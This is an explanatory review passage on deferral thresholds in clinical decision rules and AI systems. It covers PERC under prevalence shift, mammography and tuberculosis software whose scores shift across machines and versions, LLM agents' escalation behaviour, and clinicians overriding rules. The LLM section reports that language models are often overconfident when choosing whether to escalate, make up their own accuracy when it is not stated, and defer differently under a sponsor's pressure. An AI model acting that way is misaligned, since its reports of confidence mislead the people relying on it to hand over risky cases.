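Label shift, meaning the change in prevalence alone, could account for most of the increase in the miss rate. With the sensitivity and specificity from the American study, a prevalence of 21.3% gives a predicted miss rate of 4.4%. But the same calculation predicts that the rule would clear 21% of patients, and it cleared only 13%, so the patients without the condition must have changed as well.

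Geersing, Takada and colleagues (2022) found the same mixture in a larger analysis, *Ruling out pulmonary embolism across different healthcare settings*. They pooled individual records from 23 studies and tested PERC in patients whom another checklist, the Wells rule, had rated as unlikely to have a clot. The miss rate was 1.12% among people who had come to an emergency department on their own initiative, where prevalence averaged 7%, and 6.01% among patients referred by another doctor, where prevalence averaged 20%.

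The rule's sensitivity was 96% in self-referral emergency care and 98% among referred patients, but its specificity fell from 22% to 12%. Age probably explains part of that fall, since the rule clears nobody aged 50 or over, and the median age of patients without an embolism was 46 in self-referral emergency care and 56 in referred care. More of the referred patients had clots, and the rule cleared a smaller share of those without, so a larger share of the patients it cleared had clots.

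Prevalence can also change because doctors test different people, even if the disease itself has not changed. Freund, Rousseau and colleagues (*PERC rule to exclude the diagnosis of pulmonary embolism*, 2015) report that the share of tested Americans who had an embolism fell from 30% to below 10%, because easy access to tests and fear of missing a clot led doctors to test people at much lower risk. A threshold that was safe for these lower-risk patients could become unsafe if doctors became more selective about whom they tested.

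### Restricting the rule to low-risk patients

The developers of PERC intended it only for patients whom the doctor already thought unlikely to have a clot. In the study by Kline and colleagues, doctors estimated each patient's probability of a clot before seeing any results. Clots were found in 3.0% of the patients they put below 15%, 10.4% of those between 15% and 40%, and 31.1% of those above 40%. Restricting the rule to the lowest group therefore cuts the prevalence of clots among the patients it is used on by more than half.

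The miss rate improved less than that suggests. Among the 1,666 patients who had both a low estimate and a clear result from the rule, 0.9% had a clot, compared with 1.2% for the rule alone. The improvement was small because the rule was less sensitive in the low-suspicion group. It missed 15 of the group's approximately 163 patients with clots, a sensitivity of roughly 91%, compared with 95.7% overall. The serious cases in a group that doctors consider safe tend to be the ones that do not look serious, and a checklist is more likely to miss those too.

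How doctors decide that a patient is at low risk also matters. When Hugli and colleagues restricted PERC to patients who scored low on the revised Geneva score, another checklist for embolism, the miss rate was 6.4%, no better than before. Freund and colleagues point out that the two checklists share several items, so a low score on one adds little to a clear result on the other. A doctor's overall impression can draw on information that neither checklist contains. Freund and colleagues cite a later European study that used the doctor's impression and found no missed clots, though only in a small group.

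French researchers then tested PERC in a randomised trial, reported in *Effect of the Pulmonary Embolism Rule-Out Criteria on Subsequent Thromboembolic Events* (2018). The trial covered 1,916 patients whom doctors considered at low risk, in 14 emergency departments that alternated between PERC and their usual procedure. Over three months, one patient in the PERC group (0.1%) was found to have an embolism that doctors had missed at the first visit, compared with none in the other group. The upper confidence limit for the difference was 0.8 percentage points, below the researchers' preset margin of 1.5 points. In the PERC group, 13% of patients had CT scans, compared with 23% in the other group.

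This is good evidence that the restricted rule is safe in European patients like these. But under the usual procedure, doctors found an embolism at the first visit in only 2.7% of patients, so the trial could not show whether the rule works where clots are common. The 0.1% is also a share of everyone in the PERC group, including patients who went on to have tests, so the miss rate among cleared patients must be somewhat higher. Truong (2023) adds, in *Safety of the pulmonary embolism rule-out criteria rule*, that the trial did not report how many eligible patients it failed to enrol, and that the PERC group contained more low-probability patients. This suggests that doctors may have been more selective about whom they enrolled in that group.

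The evidence is mixed at intermediate and high prevalence. Truong cites a large European study with a miss rate of 1.2% at a prevalence of 11.4%. But for referred patients whom doctors judged to be at low risk, the sensitivity and specificity that Geersing and colleagues report imply a miss rate of about 4% at a prevalence of 20%, with wide uncertainty. The restriction seems to work to the extent that it lowers prevalence, and a hospital can't assume that its doctors' judgement will do so. Kline and colleagues advised that, before any doctor relies on the rule, every hospital should run a pilot in which doctors continue to test everyone.

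An AI system can have the same kind of entry condition, with staff or a separate check screening cases before they reach the threshold. The PERC studies suggest that such a condition helps most when it uses information the model doesn't have.

### Why confidence scores fail on unfamiliar cases

Label shift doesn't change how cases rank by confidence, so moving the threshold can compensate for it. Unfamiliar inputs can make that ranking unreliable, because a confidence score doesn't measure how familiar an input is.

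A simple classifier adds up the evidence in a case into a number z and converts it to a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−z)). At z = 0 the case sits on the boundary between the two answers, and the probability is 50%. At z = 3 it is 95%, and at z = 6 it is 99.8%. The further a case lies from the boundary, the more confident the model is, even if the training data contained nothing similar. If a blood test comes back twice as high as any value in the training data, z may double and the model may become nearly certain. A confidence threshold then clears the unfamiliar case instead of deferring it. Neural networks are more complicated, but their last step is usually a version of the same formula, so the same thing can happen with them.

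To test how much this matters, Rabanser and Papernot compared each model with an ideal one that has the same overall accuracy but ranks its answers perfectly, so it defers all its wrong answers before any right ones. If a is the overall accuracy and c is the coverage, the ideal model's accuracy on the cases it answers is 1 when c ≤ a and a/c when c > a. With perfect ranking, a model that is right 80% of the time could answer 80% of cases without an error, and at 90% coverage it would be right on 89% of the cases it answered. The gap between this ideal curve of accuracy against coverage and the model's real one shows how badly the model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones.

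They then changed the data by shearing, rotating and moving a synthetic set of points, and by using standard photographs with increasingly severe digital corruption. They also used Camelyon17, a set of tissue images for detecting cancer whose test images come from a different hospital than the training images. As the shift grew, the real curves fell further below the ideal ones. The models had become confidently wrong, so refusing the low-confidence cases no longer left the easy ones.

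Part of the widening may come from lower accuracy, because a model that makes more errors can misrank more of them even if its ranking ability is no worse than before. The tumour images also represent only one move between hospital systems, and the experiments counted all errors equally, whereas in triage a miss is far worse than a false alarm. Still, the result weakens the common hope that a model will detect unfamiliar cases and defer them to humans.

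Medical models that answer in written text may report unreliable confidence even before the cases change. *OmniMed-Jev* (Tang and Chen, 2026) summarises a series of studies in which such models' reported confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right. One reason is that these models compute probabilities for the next word, not for the diagnosis. Training that makes them more useful also tends to inflate their confidence. When Tang and Chen built a model that assigns a probability to each possible answer, calibration errors shrank by up to a factor of ten. The test sets had only 126 to 200 cases for each type of task, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

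### Slow drift

The cases can also change gradually within a single hospital. Suppose the system in the worked example handles 10,000 cases a month and its sensitivity falls by 0.2 percentage points each month. Each month then has one more miss and one fewer deferral than the month before. That change is hard to notice from one month to the next, but after 40 months sensitivity is down to 90% and there are 50 misses a month instead of 10.

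Guan and colleagues describe several long-running studies of such drift. One nine-year study followed seven models for predicting acute kidney injury. The models ranked patients about as well at the end as at the start, but their predicted probabilities matched outcomes less closely over time because the rate of kidney injury changed, as did its relationship to the predictors. Models for predicting death within 30 days of admission drifted in a similar way.

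If the event a model predicts becomes rarer, the model overstates the risk and a fixed threshold defers too many cases, which wastes reviewers' time but is fairly safe. If the event becomes more common, the model understates the risk and the system clears cases it should defer. For example, if the prevalence of sepsis doubles from 10% to 20% with no change in how patients present, patients given a 5% risk actually have a risk of about 11%. Recalibration can correct these errors if the model still ranks patients by risk as well as it did before, as was the case in the kidney study.

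A model's ability to rank cases can decline. Guan and colleagues also report a British study of heart surgery from 2012 to 2019 in which five machine-learning models got worse at predicting risk as the data and the importance of different variables changed. In Maryland, a study of 1.83 million hospital discharge records found that models predicting death in hospital stayed useful for more than a year and then gradually declined. Testing a model on held-back portions of the same data, the standard check before deployment, was a poor guide to how long it would stay useful. This is to be expected, since data from the same period can't reflect later changes.

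The kidney study therefore doesn't show that ranking is generally stable. The models in these studies differed in their outcomes, inputs and time spans, and operators have no known rate of decline by which to schedule the next check.

### Groups that one threshold serves badly

A system can also have a good overall miss rate but a bad one for some of the people it serves. *The Margin Knows the Background* (2026) describes how to measure this by applying one threshold to everyone and calculating coverage and selective risk separately for each group.

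The baseline in the worked example could include such a group without the totals showing it. Suppose 10% of the cases come from patients for whom sensitivity is only 90%, while prevalence and specificity are the same for everyone. These patients have 50 serious cases, and the system misses 5. The other 90% have 450 serious cases, and the system also misses 5. The total is still 10 misses among 4,760 cleared cases, but the miss rate is 1.04% in the small group and 0.12% in the rest. If the small group then grows from 10% to 40% of all cases, total misses rise from 10 to about 23 and deferrals barely change. This is an ordinary case of covariate shift, because the model performs as before in both groups but the hospital sees more patients from the group where the model does worse.

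*Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) reviews earlier research in which letting a model abstain can widen the accuracy gap between groups, and can even lower accuracy for the group that already had the lowest accuracy. One might instead expect abstention to protect groups the model has seen less often, since it should be less confident about them.

One of the datasets in *The Margin Knows the Background* pairs land birds and water birds with land or water backgrounds, and mismatched pairs are rare in training. A model that relies heavily on the background will often label a water bird over land "land bird" with high confidence. When the bird is clear enough to outweigh the background, the model answers correctly, but the conflicting evidence lowers its confidence. Suppose it is right on 700 of 1,000 mismatched pictures, but on only 240 of the 400 it is most confident about. A threshold that lets the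 model answer only those 400 lowers its accuracy on mismatched pictures from 70% to 60%, even as it raises its accuracy on the matched ones.

*Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) also criticizes abstention based on confidence, saying that it affects small subgroups unequally. It adds that researchers usually check fairness only for broad groups, so differences among smaller ones go unaddressed. A practical reason for this is that a subgroup making up 1% of the worked example has about five serious cases in 10,000, far too few to tell a sensitivity of 98% from one of 80%.

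A fixed threshold does not always produce uneven abstention rates across groups. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) examined models that predict how students will answer questions, with a threshold that made them abstain on about 20% of cases. The abstention rate was between 19% and 22% for every gender category in all three types of model, but it rose with age, from 15–18% in the younger school years to 22–29% in the older ones. The study attributes this rise to differences in difficulty, not to unfair treatment. An operator who wanted equal rates across ages would need a separate threshold for each age group. Even with equal rates, one group could still have more errors than others among the cases the model answers.

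## How new equipment, software and models move the threshold

A deferral threshold is a cut-off on a model's scores. When a hospital installs a new scanner or a vendor releases a new version of its model, the same patient can receive a different score. The same threshold can then send different cases to humans.

As with drifting probabilities, a new cut-off can fully repair this only if the order of the cases stays the same. If each old score s becomes h(s) and the order is unchanged, an operator who moves the cut-off from t to h(t) clears the same cases as before.

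### A software upgrade in breast screening

The most detailed evidence comes from *Impact of different mammography systems on artificial intelligence performance* (de Vries, Colosimo and colleagues, 2023), a study of breast screening in north-east Scotland. The study tested Mia, a commercial AI product, on mammograms (breast X-rays) from 55,916 women screened between 2016 and 2019. Mia gives each set of images a score between 0 and 1, and its vendor supplied a cut-off of 0.1117. Women whose images scored at or above the cut-off would be recalled for more tests, and the rest would get the all-clear. The study used old images, so Mia did not affect anyone's care.

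At the vendor's cut-off, Mia would have recalled 48.3% of the women, whereas the screening service had recalled 5.0%. Mia ranked cases well, with an AUC of 0.95, so the problem was mainly the cut-off. The vendor had trained and tested Mia on machines from four manufacturers, but nobody had evaluated it on the Hologic Selenia Dimensions, the machine this service used.

The vendor then used a separate sample of local images to set a new cut-off of 0.2938, which exposed a second problem. On four of the five mammography machines, Mia's recall rate jumped on a particular date and stayed high. Information stored with the images showed that each jump coincided with an upgrade of the machine's own software from version 1.7 to 1.8. Mia's monthly recall rate ranged from 8% to 13% on the old software and from 24% to 39% on the new.

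Mia had not changed. The women screened probably had not changed either, because the first human reader recalled about the same share of them before and after the upgrade. The four machines also received the upgrade at different times, which makes a coincidence unlikely. How the upgrade changed the images is less clear, because it included several enhancements that could have affected them.

The vendor therefore set one cut-off for each software version, 0.2712 for the old and 0.4319 for the new. The table compares the results for the 45,444 women whose images the vendor had not used to set the cut-offs. Screening had found cancer in 303 of them.

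| | Women recalled | Cancers caught, of 303 |
|---|---|---|
| Mia, vendor's original cut-off | 21,929 (48.3%) | 298 |
| Mia, one cut-off per software version | 5,896 (13.0%) | 277 |
| First human reader | 2,446 (5.4%) | 261 |

The new cut-offs spared about 16,000 women a recall but missed 21 more cancers, or one for about every 760 recalls avoided. By the cost rule, they are an improvement only if missing one cancer is less bad than about 760 recalls. With the new cut-offs, Mia would also have recalled 47 of 138 women whom the human readers had cleared but whose cancers were found between screening rounds.

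This failure was in the safer direction because the upgrade raised the scores. It was also easy to see, because a change in the images also shifts the scores of harmless cases, which make up nearly all of the traffic, and so changes the deferral rate. A fall in sensitivity alone barely changes that rate, as the worked example showed.

Resetting the cut-off was harder than identifying the problem. The vendor's sample included 200 women with confirmed cancer, but the vendor needed 35 more cancers from after the upgrade to set the second cut-off. This service finds about 150 cancers a year through screening, so collecting 200 new ones would take about 16 months. De Vries and colleagues expect many centres to lack the data or expertise to reset a cut-off themselves, and suggest a national framework with representative datasets. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in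 breast screening*, the developer used 10,000 cases from each of two centres to set the local cut-offs.

### Other machines and other products

The Scottish study covered one product in one region, but newer studies have found the same problem elsewhere. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested Google's system on 115,973 women from five British screening services. The system recalled 6.3% of women imaged on an older Hologic machine and 10.9% of those imaged on the Selenia Dimensions. The unrelated product in the Scottish study also recalled too many women imaged on the Selenia Dimensions.

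Kelly and colleagues also ran the system live at two London services, without letting it influence care. They had set its cut-offs on images from about 2016, and the live test began in late 2023. After roughly two weeks, the system would have recalled 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. The researchers reset the cut-offs to bring the AI's recall rate within 2 percentage points of the human rate. The AI's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%, while the human rate was 4.7% at both services. The first service just met the target, but the AI's rate at the second was still more than 5 points above the human rate.

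The AUC was 0.98 in both the old and the live data, so the system still ranked women well. New machines were probably only part of the cause, because the human readers had also become more selective since 2016 and the mix of cases had changed. Kelly and colleagues used the recall rate as their guide because most cancer outcomes were not yet known after two weeks. That is practical, but an operator cannot learn from a recall rate whether the extra recalls would have found cancers.

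Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, found the more dangerous kind of error. They ran 22,673 mammograms from a Swiss screening programme, taken on three types of machine, through a commercial product that scores images from 0 to 100. The best single cut-off for all three types was 23. They then found the best cut-off for each type separately. The table counts only cancers the programme found through screening.

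| Machine | Flagged at 23 | Cancers missed at 23 | Machine's own cut-off | Cancers missed at own cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | 23.5% | 2 of 62 | 37 | 4 of 62 |
| GE | 22.7% | 2 of 20 | 30 | 2 of 20 |
| Philips | 5.0% | 12 of 33 | 16 | 8 of 33 |

The AI gave images from the Philips machine much lower scores, by about 10 points on average after adjustment for the women's age, breast density and history. With the same cut-off for every machine, it cleared 95% of the women on the Philips machine and missed more than a third of their cancers. A manager who looked only at workload would have thought the AI worked best on that machine, because it flagged so few women.

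A separate cut-off helped, but the AI still missed 8 of the 33 cancers in the Philips images, which suggests that it also ranked those images less well. According to the vendor, most of the training images came from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines, and Blum and colleagues suspect that too few came from Philips. They conclude that a programme may have to stop using an AI on some machines, even though this product was licensed for all three.

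The numbers of cancers are small, and the researchers chose and tested the cut-offs on the same images, which makes the machine-specific cut-offs look better than they would on new images. They also weighted sensitivity and specificity equally, which suits cancer screening poorly. But the gap between Philips and the other two machines is too large to be due to these weaknesses alone.

*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, concludes that a programme buys a particular version of an AI, calibrated for particular machines, and that neither the AI nor the machines are likely to stay the same for the length of the contract.

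### Chest X-ray software for tuberculosis

Tuberculosis programmes face the same problem when the AI software changes but the X-ray machine does not. The software gives each chest X-ray an abnormality score, and people who score above a cut-off have their sputum tested in a laboratory. Each programme chooses its own cut-off based on how common the disease is and how many tests it can afford.

*CAD4TB software updates* compared three versions of one widely used product on the same X-rays. The versions ranked people almost equally well, with AUCs of 0.78, 0.79 and 0.80, but their scores were distributed very differently across the 100-point scale.

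| Version | Median score | Sensitivity at 40 | Specificity at 40 | Cut-off that comes closest to a radiologist's sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28 | 79.8% | 57.4% | 40 |
| 6 | 35 | 88.9% | 33.3% | 47 |
| 7 | 11 | 66.7% | 84.6% | 20 |

A programme that updated from version 6 to version 7 and left its cut-off at 40 would miss 22 more of every 100 people with tuberculosis. It would also send far fewer people for laboratory tests, which staff could easily mistake for a sign that the new version was better. Version 7 had the highest AUC, but the difference could have been due to chance. With a cut-off of 20, it would have detected as many people with tuberculosis as version 5 did at 40.

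The size of the change varies between products. *Comparing different versions of computer-aided detection products* found that the newer versions of both CAD4TB and a competitor, qXR, performed better than the older ones. qXR's scores changed much less than CAD4TB's, which suggests that its model had changed less. Since buyers cannot see inside either product, the study recommends evaluating each new version as a new product. But Codlin, Vo and colleagues (2025) noted in *Comparison of different Lunit INSIGHT CXR software versions* that nobody had yet independently compared the versions of this third product, although the World Health Organization recommended it.

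A new model is easier to check than a new machine. Before switching models, a programme can run both versions on the same stored X-rays, with known outcomes. There are no stored X-rays from a new machine, so the programme has to wait for new patients and their results.

### Language models that decide when to escalate

In all of these systems, someone chose the cut-off and wrote it down. A language model agent, which takes actions on a person's behalf, often decides for itself when to hand a case to a human. It effectively has a threshold, but nobody set it, and the only way to find it is to test the model.

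DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju ran such a test on eight models from four families. The four main tasks came from records of real decisions, such as whether a lender approved a loan or whether readers found a comment toxic. Each trial had two turns. In the first, the model read the case and a statement of how accurate a simple rule was for cases of that kind, then made a prediction. In the second, it saw its own prediction and chose whether to act on it or escalate to a human.

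Because the stated accuracy varied, the researchers could plot how often each model escalated at each level. They fitted a straight line to the results to find the accuracy at which the model escalated half the time, which they call its implicit threshold, p*. Under the cost rule, this threshold is justified if an error costs as much as 1/(1 − p*) reviews.

| Model | Implicit threshold | Cost of an error that would justify it |
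|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 reviews |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 reviews |
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 reviews |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 reviews |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 reviews |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | none |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 reviews |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% | none |

A threshold over 100% means that, on the fitted line, the model would escalate more than half the time even if it were certain to be right. Model size did not predict caution. The larger Qwen model escalated more readily than the smaller one, but GPT-5-mini escalated much less readily than the smaller GPT-5-nano. An operator who replaced nano with mini to get better answers would have moved the threshold from 91% to 53% without changing the instructions. The threshold is only a rough summary, because some models' escalation rates rose and fell as accuracy increased instead of declining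 steadily.

The researchers also estimated the accuracy implied by each model's escalation decisions. They removed the statement about accuracy, measured how often the model escalated, and found the stated accuracy that would have produced the same rate. By this measure, models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition. GPT-5-mini's implied accuracy averaged 80%, close to its actual 78%, but it was up to 38 points too low on some loan cases and up to 27 points too high on some toxic comments.

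DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then tried to correct the thresholds by telling the models that a wrong action was four times as bad as escalating, which makes 75% the right threshold. They counted how often each model chose correctly between acting and escalating.

| | GPT-5-mini | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 64.7% | 62.0% |
| Costs stated | 75.8% | 63.9% |
| More reasoning | 73.2% | 61.9% |
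| Costs stated and more reasoning | 87.1% | 78.8% |

Stating the costs helped Qwen little unless it also reasoned at length before choosing. Even with the best combination, GPT-5-mini was wrong on about one case in eight.

Fine-tuning (further training on examples) worked better. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked answers showing how to calculate the expected cost of acting from the stated accuracy and compare it with the cost of escalating. The model then made the right choice essentially 100% of the time, including on a task it had not trained on.

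The result is less impressive than it sounds because the prompt stated the model's accuracy, the one number that is hard to know. When the researchers removed that statement, the model made up a figure, usually between 75% and 85%, and its average score fell to about 84%. Even that average overstates the model's ability, because it includes cases where errors are so serious that escalating is right at almost any accuracy and a made-up figure does no harm. When an error counted four times as much as a review, the model chose correctly only 48% to 68% of the time. Fine-tuning had trained it to apply the rule for weighing errors against reviews, but not to estimate its own chance of being right.

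All of the tasks had two possible answers and fixed, known costs, which makes them simpler than most real work. The models are also older than the leading ones of late 2026, and several are small. Newer models still differ in how often they defer. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) gave three Claude models data from drug studies in which the choice of analysis could decide the result. When the instructions did not say which analysis came first, the smallest model deferred to a human on 35 of 200 such studies, the middle one on 241 of 300 and the largest on 198 of 200. When the instructions included pressure from the study's sponsor, the smallest model deferred most and the largest least. Any guarantee based on deferral behaviour would need to be re-established for every model and every update.

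### When one version replaces another

Comparisons between different models say little about how much one model's threshold moves when its supplier updates it. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, propose a direct measure, which is the share of cases on which two successive versions choose different outcomes, such as answering, abstaining or escalating:

D = Pr[g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x)],

where g(x) is the outcome that a version chooses for case x. An operator estimates D by running both versions on the same set of test cases.

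This measure can detect a change that leaves the deferral rate the same. In the worked example, suppose an update clears 500 cases that the old version deferred and defers 500 that the old version cleared. The deferral rate stays at 52.4%, but D is 10%. If the newly cleared cases are typical of deferred ones, about 47 of them are serious, and misses rise from 10 to about 56. A real update would probably swap cases near the cut-off, where fewer are serious, so it would do less harm.

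D counts improvements and mistakes alike, so someone still has to inspect the cases that changed. It also leaves out cases where both versions answer but give different answers. Abbas and colleagues report no measurements of D.

Some disagreement would appear even without an update, because language models do not always make the same choice twice. In *DelegationBench* (2026), ten models decided whether to act or ask the user first, and their decisions changed on about a fifth of the scenarios over five identical trials. To interpret D, an operator therefore also needs to run the old version twice and measure how often its decisions differ between runs.

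An update can also turn right answers into wrong ones while raising average accuracy. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, call these cases negative flips. In their study of small open models, each old model had solved between 43 and 125 of one set of programming problems, and its updated version failed 10 to 17 of those.

Sheng and Lu looked for a warning sign that would let an operator send risky cases to a person or back to the old model. The new model's confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics. Measures of how much the two versions' probabilities differed helped more often on harder mathematics and code. No single sign worked best everywhere, and combining several rarely helped. Most of these signs require access to the internals of both versions, which companies selling a model as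 an online service do not provide.

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, studied language models that act as judges, scoring other work so that software can compare the score with a cut-off. They describe a judge's score as

score = g(w · z + b),

where z holds the judge's ratings of separate qualities, such as soundness and novelty, w is the weight on each quality, b is an overall offset, and g converts the total to the scoring scale. They had old and new versions of three open models score the same research proposals, and found a different kind of change in each.

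Qwen's scores changed mainly in their offset. Version 3.6 scored proposals about a third of a standard deviation higher than version 3.5. Moving the cut-off can correct most of a change like that.

Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones, so no single adjustment could make the two match.

Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score. It still wrote specific comments on each one and could list the proposals' flaws, but its scores no longer distinguished most proposals from one another. Rewording the instructions restored some of the spread. The same model did not cluster its scores this way when it scored computer code, so its results on one task were no guide to its results on another.

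If an operator had used these judges to select the top 30% of proposals, updating the judges would have changed 37% of the selection for Qwen, 39% for Gemma and 59% for Mistral. Some of that change came from the judges' ordinary inconsistency, and the updates accounted for the other 12, 35 and 14 percentage points, respectively.

Zhang and Yang propose checking a new judge before it goes into use, which takes about 200 model calls. The operator has both versions score a small set of typical items and first looks for a collapsed scale. If the scale has collapsed, the operator should not use the new judge. If the order has changed, the operator should rescore everything or keep the old judge. If only the offset has moved, recalibrating is enough.

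Zhang and Yang tried their check on OpenAI's move from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5. The two versions put 12.5% of the 48 test items on different sides of the cut-off, and the check recommended calibration. In the larger pool of proposals, the versions disagreed on 33%, which calibration reduced to 19%. The check identified the right kind of problem but greatly understated its size. Zhang and Yang also settled its criteria after seeing some of their data, so it needs more tests on updates they did not choose.

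Operators can run such a check only if they know about the update, and with a model that runs on the supplier's computers, they may not. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) describes faults at Anthropic in 2025 that sent up to 16% of requests for one model to the wrong place, with no change visible to customers. It also cites a study in which the share of GPT-4's code that ran as written fell from 52% to 10% in three months of 2023, under the same version name. A change in formatting alone can stop code from running, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that the model had become worse at programming, but software that relied on the code would have failed either way.

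*Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) happened to record such a change. The researchers put the same questions to several chatbots every day for a month. On day 15, Mistral moved their account to a new interface, and its chatbot's stated confidence and scores dropped that day and stayed lower. The main sign visible to a user was a renamed menu option. Any system that deferred cases below a fixed level of that confidence would have started deferring more of them that day.

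### Deciding, asking and deferring

A language model that is unsure can ask for more information instead of acting or escalating. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes asking from deferring. A model that asks keeps control of the case, and the answer is expected to settle it, whereas a model that defers gives the case up. Asking is worthwhile only if the expected value of the information outweighs the burden of the question. A system that counts both as "not acting" cannot distinguish cases that need one more fact from cases that need a human's judgement.

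In *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, Yang and Wu (2026) let three recent models make a diagnosis, ask for one more piece of evidence or defer to a clinician. The models faced this choice in 200 situations: 50 invented patients, each with 25%, 50%, 75% and then all of the evidence revealed. The models did not know how much was still hidden.

The three models disagreed on what to do in 137 of the 200 situations. Even with all the evidence revealed, they disagreed on 37 of the 50 patients. Gemini 3.7 Flash made a diagnosis 92% of the time once it had three-quarters of the evidence. Qwen 3.8 27B asked for more evidence on half of the patients even after it had seen all of it. GPT-5.6 Terra deferred more often than Gemini. Some of these differences may reflect different settings, since the researchers turned off extended reasoning for the GPT model but did not set it for the other two.

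Receiving the fact it had asked for made Qwen more likely to give a diagnosis, but not clearly more likely to give a correct one. It gave a diagnosis 68% of the time after receiving that fact, compared with 57% after a fact chosen at random. It gave a correct diagnosis in 44% of all situations with the requested fact and 38% with the random one, a difference that could be due to chance.

Yang and Wu also tested Qwen on the same situations with only two options, to decide or abstain. Adding the option to ask greatly changed which cases the model kept. It avoided 14 of the 32 wrong diagnoses it had made before, but it no longer reached a correct diagnosis on its own in 43 of the 105 situations where it had previously done so. It also reached a correct diagnosis in 15 of the 63 situations where it had abstained. Overall, correct diagnoses fell from 105 to 78 and wrong ones only from 32 to 30,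 so the error rate among the cases it decided rose from 23% to 28%.

Adding one option to the instructions moved the threshold, even though the model, the patients and the evidence were the same in both tests. The patients were invented, however, and nobody has established which action was best in each situation.

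## How clinicians override rules and alerts

A well-placed threshold on a score that ranks cases well can still do little good if people don't follow it. An override is a human decision to act against what a rule, alert or model recommends. A doctor may test a patient whom the rule would clear, which takes time and money, or skip the test for a patient whom the rule would defer, which risks a missed diagnosis.

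### The Canadian CT Head Rule trial

The Canadian CT Head Rule has seven criteria, and a patient with a minor head injury who meets none of them can go without a CT scan. In a validation study of 2,707 patients, the rule identified every important brain injury, and the results suggested that hospitals could safely scan as few as 62.4% of such patients.

The rule's developers then tested whether promoting it would reduce scanning. Their trial covered 4,531 patients at 12 Canadian emergency departments between 2002 and 2005. They paired hospitals with similar scanning rates, randomly chose one from each pair to promote the rule, and compared a year before the change with a year after.

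At the six intervention hospitals, doctors agreed to follow the rule, attended a one-hour teaching session and received pocket cards and posters. Each time they ordered a scan, they had to fill in a checklist, either ticking the criteria the patient met or giving a reason for overriding the rule. The checklist was mandatory, but doctors completed it for only 909 of the 1,166 patients they sent for a scan.

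Scanning rose from 62.8% to 76.2% of patients at the intervention hospitals and from 67.5% to 74.1% at the control hospitals. The difference between the two groups could be due to chance (p = 0.16), so the trial doesn't show that promoting the rule increased scanning. The researchers had hoped for a relative reduction of 15% but found no sign of one.

Among the 897 patients with a usable checklist, the rule flagged all 88 important injuries, a sensitivity of 100% (95% confidence interval 96% to 100%). The researchers also searched for return visits and neurosurgery admissions and found no missed injuries at any hospital.

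Doctors interpreted the rule correctly in 82.5% of cases. Their common mistakes were classing an ordinary accident as dangerous and overlooking patients who were still not fully alert two hours after the injury. They scanned 141 patients whom the rule would have cleared and did not scan 6 whom it would have deferred.

The overrides explain only part of the result. Doctors scanned 1,166 of about 1,530 patients, or 76.2%. Without the 141 overrides, the rate would still have been 67%. If overrides were equally common among the scans without a checklist, removing those too would have lowered the rate to about 64%, still slightly above the rate before the trial.

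The intervention hospitals started with a scanning rate of 62.8%, almost exactly the rate the validation study had suggested was achievable, so there was little scanning left to cut. The researchers had expected a starting rate of 80%. Seven of the 12 hospitals had taken part in earlier studies of the rule, and their doctors may already have been using it.

### Why doctors scanned anyway

Curran, Brehaut and colleagues (2013), in *Understanding the Canadian adult CT head rule trial*, interviewed eight doctors from four of the intervention hospitals. Distrust of the research was not the problem, since seven of the eight considered the evidence for the rule strong. Their reasons were mostly practical:

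- Several could not remember all the criteria without a written copy, and half found some criteria unclear, especially what counted as a dangerous accident.
- Five said that scanners were so easy to use that they had less reason to apply the rule.
- Five said that a patient's anxiety influenced them, and half relied on their own judgement when they felt uncertain.
- Most mentioned the pressure to move patients through the department, but they disagreed about what followed from it. One said a scan freed up a bed sooner, and another said it added an hour or two to the patient's stay.

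Doctors gave further reasons in interviews with the trial's researchers. Some said a scan had become the local standard of care. Others did not accept the rule's definition of an unimportant injury and thought even trivial findings should be on record. Many said they could easily get around the rule without consequences.

A clearer form might help doctors who forget the criteria, but it wouldn't help those who disagree with the rule's purpose and want to find injuries it deliberately ignores. The interviews can't show how common each reason was. Curran and colleagues invited 32 doctors, and eight accepted. Three of the eight had led the trial at their own hospital, so those three probably thought better of the rule than their colleagues did.

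### A different rule in the same hospitals

The same group ran a second trial in the same emergency departments at about the same time, testing the Canadian C-Spine Rule, which identifies which patients need imaging for a possible neck injury. The researchers promoted the rule in nearly the same way, with an agreement among doctors, a one-hour session and a mandatory reminder on the order form. This time imaging at the intervention hospitals fell from 61.7% to 53.3%. *Implementation of the Canadian C-Spine Rule* (Stiell, Clement and colleagues, 2009) reports that the difference from the control hospitals was statistically significant and that doctors missed no fractures.

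The contrast makes some explanations for the CT Head result less likely, because these doctors were not opposed to rules in general and a short lesson with a checklist could change what they did. But two trials can't show which difference between the rules mattered. Any of three things could explain the result: head scans were becoming faster and easier to get, doctors may have worried more about missing a brain injury than a neck fracture, and head scanning had started close to the rate the rule would produce.

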